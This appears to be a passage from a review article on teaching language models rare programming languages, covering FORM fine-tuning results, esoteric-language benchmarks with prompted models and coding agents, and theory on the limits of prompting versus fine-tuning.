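| Model | 664-Deterministic, right | Instruct-100, runs | Instruct-100, right | Tutorial-44, runs | Tutorial-44, right | Open-32, right |
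|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORM-8B | 97.7 | 83.0 | 18.0 | 43.2 | 14.6 | 50.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 67.8 | 65.0 | 5.6 | 54.5 | 19.5 | 59.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.5 | 55.0 | 5.6 | 31.8 | 22.0 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 62.3 | 48.0 | 3.4 | 25.0 | 14.6 | 54.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.6 | 39.0 | 3.4 | 20.5 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 47.6 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 11.4 | 12.2 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.6 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 13.6 |
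| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

FORM-8B leads on the fully specified tasks, scoring 22 points higher than a model with more than 90 times as many weights. However, these tasks resemble much of FORM-8B's training data. Chargeishvili checked that no instruction appears word for word in both the training and test sets, but this check would miss reworded versions of the same problem. Spiesberger and colleagues found duplicates of this kind in Olmo 3's training data.

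On Instruct-100, 83.0% of FORM-8B's programs ran, but only 16 of the 89 that FORM could check, or 18.0%, gave the reference result. Many of the others may have been reasonable answers. One task is to find the coefficient of "a specific term" that the instruction doesn't identify, and in another the reference multiplies its result by a symbol that isn't in the instruction. A program that is correct under one reading of an instruction can fail the comparison, so 18.0% is a minimum for the share of correct programs.

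The vague instructions affect every model, but perhaps not equally. FORM-8B solved 16 of the 89 tasks and GLM-5.3 solved 5, a difference that would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.007). A similar pipeline produced both the programs used to train FORM-8B and the Instruct-100 references, so FORM-8B may have learned some of the pipeline's arbitrary choices, such as which extra symbol to include, as Chargeishvili acknowledges. The same problem arose with the labels in relation extraction.

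The tutorial tasks compare the models more fairly because a human wrote the reference programs. FORM-8B no longer leads on them, even though its training data included 43 other programs from the same book. GLM-5.2 solved nine of the 41 tasks, GLM-5.3 eight, and FORM-8B and DeepSeek-V4 Flash six each. With so few tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant. GLM-5.3 wrote 24 programs that ran but solved only eight tasks, so ranking the models by the share of programs that ran would have put it well ahead of GLM-5.2.

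Fine-tuning gave little advantage on Open-32. FORM-8B solved 11 of the 22 tasks, while DeepSeek-V4 Flash solved 9 without documentation and 12 with it. With documentation, GLM-5.3 did best of the models that weren't fine-tuned, solving 13 tasks, up from 7 without it. FORM-8B solved 14 when it had the documentation.

### What documentation and training each contribute

The most direct comparison tests versions of the same 8-billion-weight model on the same 100 open instructions. The table gives the percentage of programs that ran, with and without the 6,000 characters of documentation.

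| Version of Qwen3-8B | No documentation | Documentation |
|---|---|---|
| No FORM training | 0 | 34 |
| Trained on 2,465 fully specified tasks | 29 | 62 |
| FORM-8B, trained on all 4,633 examples | 83 | 88 |
| Same examples, without the syntax guide in any of them | 88 | 85 |

Adding documentation to the prompt raised the model's score from 0% to 34% before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning without documentation raised it to 83%. Once the model had been trained on the full mixture, documentation made little difference. One version gained 5 points and the other lost 3, and either change could be noise on 100 tasks. Chargeishvili infers that fine-tuning had already taught the model what the documentation contains.

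With the same guide, the untrained Qwen3-8B also scored much higher (34%) than two larger models, Gemma 4 (11%) and Qwen3.8-27B (8%). A lack of FORM in pretraining hardly explains the gap, since Qwen3-8B had seen almost none either. The larger models may have wrapped their programs in the wrong format or used the guide poorly. Their low scores, like the near-zero ones in relation extraction, are weak evidence of what they know.

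Training data had a large effect early on. The figures below are from an earlier version of Instruct-100 and again measure only whether programs ran.

| Share of the training mixture | Examples | Programs that ran |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.0% |
| A quarter | 1,158 | 76.2% |
| Half | 2,316 | 83.2% |
| All | 4,633 | 84.2% |

The first 1,158 examples brought most of the improvement, and the last 2,317 added one point. The model evidently needed only a modest number of examples to learn to write FORM that runs. The curve doesn't show how quickly it learned to write correct programs, which may take more data.

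The content of the examples mattered as much as their number. When Chargeishvili trained the model only on fully specified tasks, 2,465 of them, it solved 96.1% of the 664 fully specified test tasks. On the earlier version of the open instructions, only 26.7% of its programs ran, compared with 83.2% after training on 2,316 mixed examples. The narrowly trained model had clearly learned a good deal of FORM, since it could write correct programs when the instruction spelled out each step. With the documentation, its success on the open instructions rose from 29% to 62%, which suggests that it had failed partly because it did not use what it had learned.

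The figures give less support to the claim that checking the data was essential. An earlier pipeline produced up to 3,079 unverified examples, all of them code. A model trained on three quarters of these wrote programs that ran 90.1% of the time, compared with 84.2% for a model trained on the full verified set. Verification may still have made the programs correct more often, but the learning curves don't measure correctness.

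Fine-tuning did little harm to the model's other abilities. Its score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 76.5% to 73.9%, a small drop but probably a real one, since the test had 9,183 questions. The model also solved three fewer of 200 school mathematics problems and one fewer of 164 Python exercises, differences that could easily be due to chance.

*No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026), a study of two programming languages with almost no public code, found that fine-tuning a model worked better than putting examples or documentation in the same model's prompt, and that the prompts helped much less on hard tasks. Further pretraining worked better still, partly because it can use whole code files and manuals without a written instruction for each program. But in MoonBit, one of the two languages, prompting a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, worked slightly better than fine-tuning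 a Qwen model with 32 billion weights.

### A short guide and a single attempt

The FORM study was a limited test of prompting. The guide had only 6,000 characters, although Chargeishvili writes that it covered most of the syntax the benchmarks needed. The source text of the manual's chapter on modules alone is more than twice as long. The prompts also contained no solved examples, though such examples had helped a great deal in dependency parsing, and the models could not try again after an error.

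Chargeishvili argues that a single attempt measures a skill that every longer workflow needs, and that it is easier to reproduce. A single-attempt test is reasonable for comparing models under fixed conditions. It is weaker evidence of whether a physicist needs a fine-tuned model, because FORM would report many of the errors when the physicist first ran the program.

The study also left out proprietary models because of their cost and because their makers can change them without notice. Some of these models can work with FORM when they can run it. In *Analytic next-to-leading-order helicity cross sections...* (2026), Camarda, Cieri and colleagues had Claude models carry out a full calculation with FORM as the main algebra engine. The result agreed with an independent numerical calculation to within a few parts in 10,000. In *FeynFacet* (2026), OpenAI and Claude models wrote and ran programs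 for similar calculations, with FORM as one of three algebra systems. Both projects involved repeated checks and human direction, so they do not show how often the models' first attempts were right.

Documentation is not always enough, even for such models. *LQCDMaster* (2026) gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the documentation for PyQUDA, a library for simulating quarks, but none of the specialised tools in the paper's own system. Claude Code produced no working script for any of 20 tasks of the simplest type. This result is for PyQUDA rather than FORM, but it suggests that a longer manual might not have closed the gap.

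### A language model wrote the lessons

Most of the training programs came from a language model, which makes it harder to say that models lacked knowledge of FORM. Without documentation, none of the programs DeepSeek-V4 Flash wrote for Instruct-100 ran, but the same model produced the candidates for the 2,465 fully specified training examples. It could evidently write valid FORM when it had precise instructions, many attempts and a program to filter out the failures. Its score of zero on Instruct-100 was therefore partly due to how the tasks were posed.

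FORM-8B nevertheless outperformed DeepSeek on the fully specified tasks, scoring 97.7% without documentation, while DeepSeek scored 62.3% with it. A student model can outperform its teacher in this way because it trains only on the answers that passed the checks. Checking each candidate with FORM provided information that DeepSeek did not have when it wrote the program. DeepSeek could often produce a valid program eventually, but not reliably on the first attempt.

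The evidence of missing knowledge is stronger for Qwen3-8B. Without documentation, it gave no answer that FORM could verify as right. GLM-5.2, which graded Open-32 against a list of requirements, did pass two of Qwen3-8B's 32 programs. Even with the guide, two thirds of its programs for the open instructions failed to run. Training probably taught Qwen3-8B a good deal of FORM's syntax, but how much is uncertain because nobody gave the untrained model solved examples or let it correct its errors.

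The pipeline's checks also affected what FORM-8B learned. FORM rejected every training program that did not run, but only another language model checked whether the programs that ran computed the right thing. On the tutorial tasks, 19 of FORM-8B's programs ran, but only 6 gave the reference result. The loop that printed x⁵ is an error of this kind, which FORM does not reject because the program runs.

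## Writing programs in esoteric languages, with and without tools

People design esoteric programming languages as jokes, puzzles or experiments rather than for practical work. Like FORM programs, programs in these languages are rare in public code, and a computer can check them. Two studies in 2026, by overlapping teams, tested models on the same esoteric-language problems, first mostly with prompts and then with agents that could write files and run code. The best scores rose from near zero to near 100%, but the tools were not the only change between the studies.

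### Adding two numbers in Brainfuck

Urban Müller created Brainfuck in 1993 as a challenge to build the smallest possible compiler. A Brainfuck program works on a row of memory cells that each hold a number from 0 to 255, and a pointer marks the current cell. The language has eight commands. `>` and `<` move the pointer, `+` and `-` change the current cell by one, `,` reads one character of input, and `.` prints one. The brackets `[` and `]` enclose a loop that repeats until the current cell is zero.

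The program `,>,[<+>-]<.` looks as if it should read two numbers and print their sum. With the input `5 7`, it runs as follows:

| Code | What happens | Cell 0 | Cell 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `,` | Reads "5", whose character code is 53 | 53 | 0 |
| `>` | Moves to cell 1 | 53 | 0 |
| `,` | Reads the space, whose code is 32 | 53 | 32 |
| `[<+>-]`, first pass | Adds 1 to cell 0 and takes 1 from cell 1 | 54 | 31 |
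| `[<+>-]`, after 32 passes | Cell 1 reaches zero, so the loop ends | 85 | 0 |
| `<` | Moves back to cell 0 | 85 | 0 |
| `.` | Prints character 85 | 85 | 0 |

Character 85 is "U", but the right answer is 12. A correct program has to skip the space, turn character codes into numbers and turn the sum back into digits. It also has to handle minus signs and sums such as 300, which don't fit in one cell. These steps are easy to understand, but in Brainfuck they take thousands of characters, and one misplaced `>` can break everything after it.

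### Low coverage, but not zero

Sharma and Chopra (2026) chose five esoteric languages for *EsoLang-Bench* because models had probably seen little of them. In Befunge-98, commands sit on a two-dimensional grid and execution can move in four directions. Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Unlambda has functions but no variables, and Shakespeare programs read like plays. The table shows how many GitHub repositories carried each language's tag in May 2026 and the best score any model reached with any of the study's prompting strategies.

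| Language | Tagged repositories | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

Python has between 340 and more than 60,000 times as many tagged repositories as these esoteric languages. Sharma and Chopra argue that developers also have no commercial reason to collect or generate training data for them. But the specifications are public, and the models had clearly learned some Brainfuck, since most of their failed programs ran but printed the wrong output.

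The repository counts don't predict the scores very well. Befunge-98 has fewer repositories than Whitespace, yet it was the easiest language for the models and Whitespace was the hardest. Something other than coverage must have affected the results.

### Five ways of prompting

EsoLang-Bench has 80 short problems, from printing "Hello World" to finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list. Each has six tests, and a program must pass all six to count as correct. The top models solved every problem in both Python and JavaScript, so the algorithms themselves were not too hard for them.

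Sharma and Chopra tested five models with five strategies:

1. **Zero-shot:** the model received documentation for the language and the problem.
2. **Few-shot:** the prompt also included three solved programs.
3. **Self-scaffolding:** a script ran the model's program and returned the results, and the model could revise its program up to five times.
4. **Textual self-scaffolding:** a second model call also criticised each failed program in words.
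5. **ReAct:** one model call planned the algorithm, another wrote the code, and a third analysed the failures.

The models solved only problems from the easiest quarter of the benchmark. Self-scaffolding produced the highest score, 11.2% (9 of 80 problems) in Befunge-98. Adding a critic did not help. Demonstrations raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.505).

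*EsoLang-Bench* concludes in its conference abstract that learning from a prompt "primarily activates training priors rather than enabling genuine learning". On this view, demonstrations help a model use what it learned in pretraining but cannot teach it a new language.

The experiment is weak support for such a broad claim. The zero-shot prompt already contained worked examples in the documentation, so the comparison measures only the effect of adding three more. Those three were very simple programs, which in Brainfuck printed "Hello World", echoed a line and added two integers, so they give little help with a task like sorting a list. And when nearly every score is zero, a significance test has little power to detect an effect.

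The three few-shot Brainfuck demonstrations were solutions to problems in the benchmark, so a model could have solved three problems by copying. Only two of the five models solved three, and one solved none. Unless Sharma and Chopra excluded those problems from the few-shot scoring, unfamiliarity with Brainfuck can't fully explain the low scores.

The zero on Whitespace is even harder to interpret. Models often put an English introduction or code-formatting marks around their programs, and the interpreter rejected the visible characters. Sharma and Chopra told the models to output only spaces, tabs and line breaks, but the models still added visible text. They take this as a sign that the models had hardly seen any complete Whitespace programs. Many answers failed because of their form, so they don't show whether the model understood the commands.

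### Six agents with a working computer

In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (June 2026), Sharma, Thorat and Chopra gave the problems to six coding agents. A coding agent is a language model in a program that lets it edit files and run commands. The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow.

Each agent worked through all 80 problems in one language in a single session, keeping its files from one problem to the next. It received a short reference card for the language but no solved benchmark problems. It could test programs on its own inputs any number of times, then submit up to three times per problem. After each submission, it was told how many of the six hidden tests its program had passed, but not what the tests contained. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

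| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

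These scores come from the first of three sessions. In the other two, no agent's score in any language changed by more than two problems. Whitespace, in which no model had solved a problem with a prompt, was now the easiest language for every agent.

Some agents scored high, but results varied widely. All six had an interpreter and unlimited test runs, yet three solved fewer than 7% of the Brainfuck problems. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests bug fixing in Python projects, the same six scored within 6.6 points of one another.

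When Sharma and colleagues limited the number of test runs per problem, Opus did better in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98 when allowed more runs, while Haiku stayed near the bottom at every limit. Execution feedback helps only if a model can work out from a wrong output what to change.

### Python programs that write Brainfuck

The strongest agents usually wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck instead of writing it by hand. Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming. The instructions did not suggest it.

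Opus switched methods on the fourth problem, which was to add two integers. It first submitted 1,884 characters of handwritten Brainfuck, which failed. It then wrote a small Python library and used it to generate a 24,500-character program, which passed all six tests. The library stored each number as a row of decimal digits with a separate cell for the sign, so it could handle numbers above 255. Opus kept using the library on later problems.

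A simplified function shows why this is easier:

```
def add(src, dst):
    move_to(src)
    emit("[-")
    move_to(dst)
    emit("+")
    move_to(src)
    emit("]")
```

Here `emit` adds characters to the Brainfuck program, and `move_to` works out how many `>` or `<` commands are needed and emits them. If the pointer is at cell 1, `add(1, 0)` produces `[-<+>]`, which does the same thing as the loop traced above. If it is at cell 7, `add(7, 2)` produces `[-<<<<<+>>>>>]`. The agent no longer has to count cells, because Python counts them. To fix a mistake, the agent corrects one function and regenerates the whole program.

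Sharma and colleagues then made the two strongest agents write the target language directly. GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems, down from 79, and Opus solved 27, down from 64. Both also did much worse in Befunge-98. The choice of generator language mattered far less. GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems with JavaScript and 79 with Rust, while Opus solved 63 and 55.

To enforce the ban on generators, the researchers took away the agents' access to the command line, which an agent can also use to run batches of tests or compare outputs. The drop of 37 to 50 problems therefore reflects the loss of both generators and the command line's other uses.

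Sharma and colleagues write on their project page that the ban barely affected Whitespace and Shakespeare, because the agents already solved those without a generator. This conflicts with the paper's appendix for Whitespace, where Opus writes a generator before the first problem and uses it from then on. The evidence that generators matter is much clearer for Brainfuck and Befunge-98.

### Advice and ready-made code

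To test whether the weaker agents had just not thought of using a generator, Sharma and colleagues gave three of them written advice based on Opus's work. It recommended treating Python as a compiler, storing numbers as decimal digits and fixing the generator instead of its output. In another condition, the agents also received some working helper code, but no solutions to benchmark problems. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 80.

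| Agent | Language | No help | Advice | Advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The advice barely helped, so the weaker agents needed more than the idea. With the code, Sonnet solved as many Brainfuck problems as Opus had without help. The Brainfuck code handled cell allocation, decimal arithmetic and printing, which are among the hardest parts of many of the problems. Sonnet could evidently use this code but had not managed to write a reliable version itself.

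GPT-5.4 mini's gain in Befunge-98 is harder to explain. The main code for that language was a simulator for testing programs, but the agent already had an interpreter. Having a simulator that it could read and modify may have helped, but the experiment doesn't establish what caused the gain.

### What changed between the two studies

| | March 2026, prompting | June 2026, agents |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.2, o4-mini, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5.4 and 5.4 mini, three Claude models, Kimi K2.5 |
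| Languages | Five | Four, without Unlambda |
| Tools | None that the model could control | Files, command line, interpreter |
| Feedback | None, or the results of all six tests with the expected outputs | The agent's own tests, and the number of hidden tests passed |
| Attempts | One, or up to five revisions | Three submissions after unlimited testing |
| Work kept between problems | None | All files from the session |

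Feedback alone can't explain the improvement, because three of the March strategies already returned error messages and revealed the expected outputs, which the June agents never saw. Access to tools alone can't explain it either. The March study also tested two coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.2 and Claude Code with Opus 4.5, and their highest score in any language was 13.8%, according to the study's project page.

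The best comparison would run one model under both sets of conditions. A later revision of the March paper lists GPT-5.4 among the prompted models, which would allow this comparison, but it is unclear which model produced the scores reported for GPT-5.4. They include the same 9 easy Befunge-98 problems and 5 easy Brainfuck problems that the original reported for GPT-5.2, and the p-value for demonstrations is also identical. A new run would be unlikely to match so closely.

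Kimi may be the only model tested in both studies. Sharma and colleagues call their agent Kimi K2.5, but they list the identifier for Kimi K2 Thinking, the model in the original March paper. The new conditions helped this weaker model mainly in Whitespace, where its best score rose from 0% when prompted to 31.3% as an agent. In each of the other three languages, its best prompted score was at most 2.5%, and it gained no more than 5 points as an agent.

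GPT-5.4 solved 79 Brainfuck problems with generators and the command line and 29 without them, so those tools account for about 50 problems. In March, the best prompted model solved 5 problems and the best agent solved 11. The rise from those scores to 29 could come from better models, the longer session, more testing or the new reference card, and the results of the two studies aren't enough to separate these causes.

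### Hidden ability or a different task

One reading is that the models already had the ability and the March prompts failed to elicit it. Nobody changed the agents' weights or showed them solved benchmark problems. GPT-5.4 needed only a short reference card, the results of its own tests, and what it had learned in training. Even without generators, it and Opus each solved more than 20 problems, so each must have solved some beyond the easiest 20, which no system had done in March.

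The other reading is that the agents solved a different task. In the March study, models had to write Brainfuck, while the June agents mostly wrote Python, which was abundant in their training data. When the agents had to write Brainfuck directly, they failed on nearly two thirds of the problems. By this argument, the agents solved the problems without showing that they know Brainfuck.

One could reasonably reply that a generator works only if whoever writes it knows exactly what each Brainfuck command does, and that human programmers also use compilers to avoid writing machine code by hand. The generator handles the bookkeeping, much as a script could count the characters in an entity's span. The two readings differ partly over what counts as having an ability, which doesn't matter to someone who only needs a working program.

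The June results undermine the March conclusion about learning from prompts. With fixed weights, the strongest agents found out what worked during the session and applied it to later problems, which is a form of in-context learning. Three demonstrations had barely helped earlier models. Some prior exposure surely contributed, and Sharma and colleagues do not claim that the languages were new to the agents.

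Neither study fine-tuned a model, so we can't tell whether training would have helped Haiku or Kimi more than tools did. The stronger agents' success also depended on an interpreter that could expose their mistakes. A model labelling relations in text has no equivalent, because running a program won't reveal whether the annotators chose `inception` or `org:founded`.

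## What a prompt can change, in theory

Several groups have tried to prove what a prompt can and cannot do when a model's weights are fixed. The best-known account treats a prompt as evidence about which task the model faces, which implies that no prompt can reach certain targets. Other proofs start from the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Some show severe limits on prompting, and others show almost none.

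### A prompt as evidence about the task

*The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, a 2023 survey of explanations for few-shot prompting, credits the Bayesian account to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). Bayesian inference means revising the probabilities of several hypotheses as evidence comes in. Xie and colleagues give the example of short biographies, which usually state a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict such a text well, a model has to recognise from the first words that the text is a biography. The same skill lets the model continue "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", although few real documents look like that.

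Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, set out a general version. Suppose that every training text comes from one of many tasks, and that each task has its own probabilities for the next token. The network sees the text but not the name of the task. The best possible predictor for this mixture computes:

```
P(next token | text) = sum over tasks of P(task | text) × P(next token | task, text)

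P(task | text) is proportional to P(text | task) × P(task)
```

P(task) is the prior, the task's share of the training data. P(task | text) is the posterior, the task's weight given the text. No predictor has a lower average error on the mixture than one that weights each task's predictions by this posterior. Because training lowers the network's prediction error, a flexible enough network with enough training should come close to that predictor.

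A prompt acts through the second line of the formula. Suppose a model gives a common labelling scheme a prior of 0.999 and a rare one 0.001, and each demonstration is ten times as probable under the rare scheme. Three demonstrations multiply the odds by 1,000, which makes the two schemes about equally likely. Five demonstrations raise the rare scheme's probability to 99%. But if the rare scheme has a prior of zero, its weight stays at zero however many demonstrations the prompt contains.

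The proof by Xie and colleagues assumes that pretraining included the prompted task. To test what happens when it didn't, they trained small networks on 1,000 artificial documents generated from five "concepts", each a different pattern of which tokens tend to follow which. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations when a prompt used one of the five concepts, but demonstrations did not help when it used a new random concept. This fits the theory, although a four-layer network trained on five concepts has learned far less than a large language model.

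### One coin or two

Genewein and colleagues tested the account on coin flips, for which the ideal predictor is easy to calculate. They trained networks on sequences of 100 flips, each from a different coin whose chance of heads was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After n flips with k heads, the ideal predictor for this mixture of coins gives the next flip a (k + 1)/(n + 2) probability of heads.

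The first target is a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A perfect predictor for this coin predicts 0.2 at every step, regardless of earlier flips. A prompt of three tails gives (0 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.2, so the first prediction is right. But the posterior is spread over many coins, and a single head would move the next prediction to 2/6, or 0.33. A prompt of 98 flips with 19 heads also gives 0.2, and a head then moves the prediction only to 21/101, or 0.208. Longer prompts can narrow the posterior further, so for any level of accuracy short of perfection, there is a prompt that achieves it. Genewein and colleagues argue that the same holds for any single task with a positive prior.

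The second target is an even mixture of two coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. Somebody picks one at random and keeps flipping it. The ideal predictor starts with a 0.5 probability of heads. After one head, the 80% coin has a posterior of 0.8, so the prediction is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The prediction never rises above 0.8, because neither coin lands heads more often than that. The table compares this predictor with the one for coins of every bias, after different prompts.

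| Heads in a row so far | Ideal for the two coins | Every bias, no prompt | Every bias, prompt of 1 head and 1 tail | Every bias, prompt of 10 heads and 10 tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.66 |

Without a prompt, the predictor does well for three flips and then overshoots, because it also allows for coins that land heads 95% of the time. The balanced prompts make it adjust too slowly, since they are evidence for a fair coin. A prompt with mostly heads or mostly tails would favour one of the two coins over the other.

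No other sequence of flips works either. The prior is flat, and a prompt with k heads and m tails multiplies it by pᵏ(1 − p)ᵐ, where p is the coin's chance of heads. The result has a single peak at k/(k + m), but the target has two equal peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8. The appendix by Genewein and colleagues confirms this for the uniform prior and for a wider family of priors. It also gives exceptions, such as pretraining on only two coins, with chances of 1/3 and 2/3, where a prompt with equally many heads and tails would leave the two equally likely.

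Pretraining had covered both coins in the mixture, so a prompt for a whole target may not exist even when pretraining covered each of its parts. The other case where prompting can fail is a new task that requires behaviour unlike that of any pretraining task. A coin with a chance of heads of exactly 0.2173 would not count as new in this sense, even if it never came up in training, because the network was trained on many similar coins.

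Fine-tuning can succeed in both cases because it changes how the network updates its internal state after each token and turns that state into a prediction, so it isn't limited to reweighting the old mixture. Training on flips from the two coins can teach the network to ignore all the others.

### Prompts made of numbers

A network first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A soft prefix is a series of vectors that an optimisation procedure chooses directly, without choosing tokens, while the network's weights stay fixed. There are only 64 possible text prompts of six coin flips, whereas six soft vectors in the networks of Genewein and colleagues contain 768 numbers, each of which can take any value. Using a soft prefix requires access to the network's internals, so nobody can type one into a chat window.

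The researchers pretrained a small transformer and an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running memory. They then adapted both networks to each target with several kinds of prefix and several kinds of weight training. They used sequences of 50 flips for adaptation and sequences of up to 200 for testing.

| Network and target | Best text prefix of six flips | Soft prefix of six vectors | Training the weights |
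|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, one coin | Short of ideal | Ideal | Ideal or close with most methods |
| Pretrained, two coins | Short of ideal | Improved, but short of ideal | Ideal with full fine-tuning, and with LoRA on the transformer |
| Untrained transformer, two coins | Ineffective | Close to ideal for 50 flips, then rapidly worse | LoRA very effective |

The text prefix failed on the single coin because six flips are too few to identify it, which a longer text prompt would fix. The failure on two coins is more informative because the theory covers only text prompts, so a soft prefix could have avoided the limit. It did not, and using 25 vectors instead of six barely helped. The test covered only one target and two small networks, so soft prefixes may still avoid the limit elsewhere.

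The Bayesian account can't explain the last row, since an untrained network has no pretraining tasks for a prefix to select. The prefix must be exploiting the transformer's random connections. It had very little effect in the untrained LSTM. If a soft prefix can make a random network predict coin flips, success with a soft prefix is weak evidence that a model could already do the task. A text prompt gives its author much less room to build the ability into the input.

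### Limits of a fixed transformer

In each transformer layer, attention changes each token's vector by adding a weighted average of information from the tokens it can attend to. A feed-forward network then processes each vector separately. A prompt can affect a token only by contributing to the attention average.

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, used this fact to construct two examples that no prompt, however long, can make a given single layer memorise. Both examples end in the same token but require different outputs. A simplified version in two dimensions shows the conflict:

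1. Without a prompt, attention gives the last token the vector (0, 0) in the first example and (0, 1) in the second. The right outputs require (1, 0) and (1, 2).
2. The prompt contributes the same vector, p, in both examples, because the same last token is reading the same prompt. The result always lies on the straight line between the original vector and p.
3. To move (0, 0) to (1, 0), p must lie further out on the horizontal axis, so its second coordinate is 0.
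4. To move (0, 1) to (1, 2), p must lie further along that line, where the second coordinate is above 2.

No vector meets both conditions. A longer prompt can change p and how heavily it counts, but the conflict remains. Fine-tuning avoids this conflict because the last token has a different vector in each example, so the feed-forward network can learn to turn each one into the right output. Wang and colleagues built three such datasets and found that adding soft vectors beyond a certain prompt length no longer reduced the error. Training the feed-forward weights, fully or with LoRA, brought the error almost to zero.

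The proof does not directly apply to real models, which have many layers. Wang and colleagues show a limit for deeper networks only under strict conditions on the weights and on the size of the numbers in the prompt.

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, proved that the number of input-output pairs a transformer can memorise from a prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length, whatever the transformer's depth. The proof is a counting argument, which is easiest to see with text prompts. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens and 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of one-token answers to 200 questions. If the model always outputs its most probable token, each prompt produces one list, so the prompts can produce at most one in every 10⁵⁰⁰ of the possible lists. Meyer and colleagues extend the argument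 to soft prompts by showing that prompts with nearly equal numbers produce nearly equal outputs. They also prove that each transformer can memorise only a limited number of pairs, however long the prompt, provided that the numbers in the prompt stay within a fixed range.

These limits apply to arbitrary pairs, but a prompt that states a rule, such as "reply with the last word of the question", can determine any number of answers. Some of a dataset's conventions follow from a short rule, while others are closer to a list of separate decisions, each of which takes up space in the prompt.

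Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, a study from September, proved several limits specific to text prompts:

- A prompt much shorter than the answer barely changes the average probability of the answer's tokens, because its influence fades as the model's own output grows.
- A prompt much longer than the query and answer drowns out the query, so the network tends to give the same answer to all queries that have the same length and last token.
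- Finding the best prompt is NP-hard. A method that did it efficiently in every case would also efficiently solve a large class of notoriously hard search problems.
- To be sure that a prompt chosen on a set of examples will also work on new ones, a developer needs more examples than the prompt has tokens, roughly speaking.

The first two results apply only beyond certain lengths, which depend on the network. A developer can't use them to work out how long a prompt for a particular model should be. Finding a good prompt is hard in the worst case, but it may still be easy for ordinary tasks.

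### Transformers that accept any task

Wang and colleagues also proved a seemingly opposite result. For any desired accuracy, there is a transformer that can approximate any reasonably smooth function when given the right soft prompt. The proof rounds inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of possible functions. It then numbers these functions and constructs a transformer that reads a number from the prompt and computes the corresponding function. With four possible inputs and four possible outputs, for example, there are 4⁴ = 256 functions, so eight binary digits in the prompt are enough to pick one, but the transformer must already contain all 256.

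The two kinds of theorem do not conflict, because they make different claims:

- **Universality:** there is some transformer for which every function has a prompt.
- **Limits:** for a given transformer, some functions have no prompt.

Proofs of universality use weights chosen for the purpose, and nothing guarantees that the pretrained weights a developer has to work with resemble them. Yu and colleagues make this point about their own results and about an earlier proof that text prompts can make a transformer run any computer program. The constructions can also be impractically large. Meyer and colleagues calculate that one of them would need a prompt longer than 10 to the power of 10⁶⁴⁰ to memorise two short input-output pairs.

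*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, August 2026) complicates this explanation by showing that a single attention layer with random weights can approximate any function from a broad class of smooth functions, given the right soft prompt. Each vector in the prompt acts as a sample point with a known value. For a new input, the layer averages these values, giving the most weight to the nearest points, so the prompt determines which function it approximates.

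This result is compatible with the limits. The conflict in the examples of Wang and colleagues arises when different queries end in the same token, which can't happen in Hsu and Lai's setting because each query is a single token and each answer a single number. Greater accuracy also requires longer prompts with larger numbers, while the ceiling of Meyer and colleagues assumes numbers within a fixed range. The construction needs soft vectors calculated for one network, so it doesn't show that ordinary text could have the same effect.

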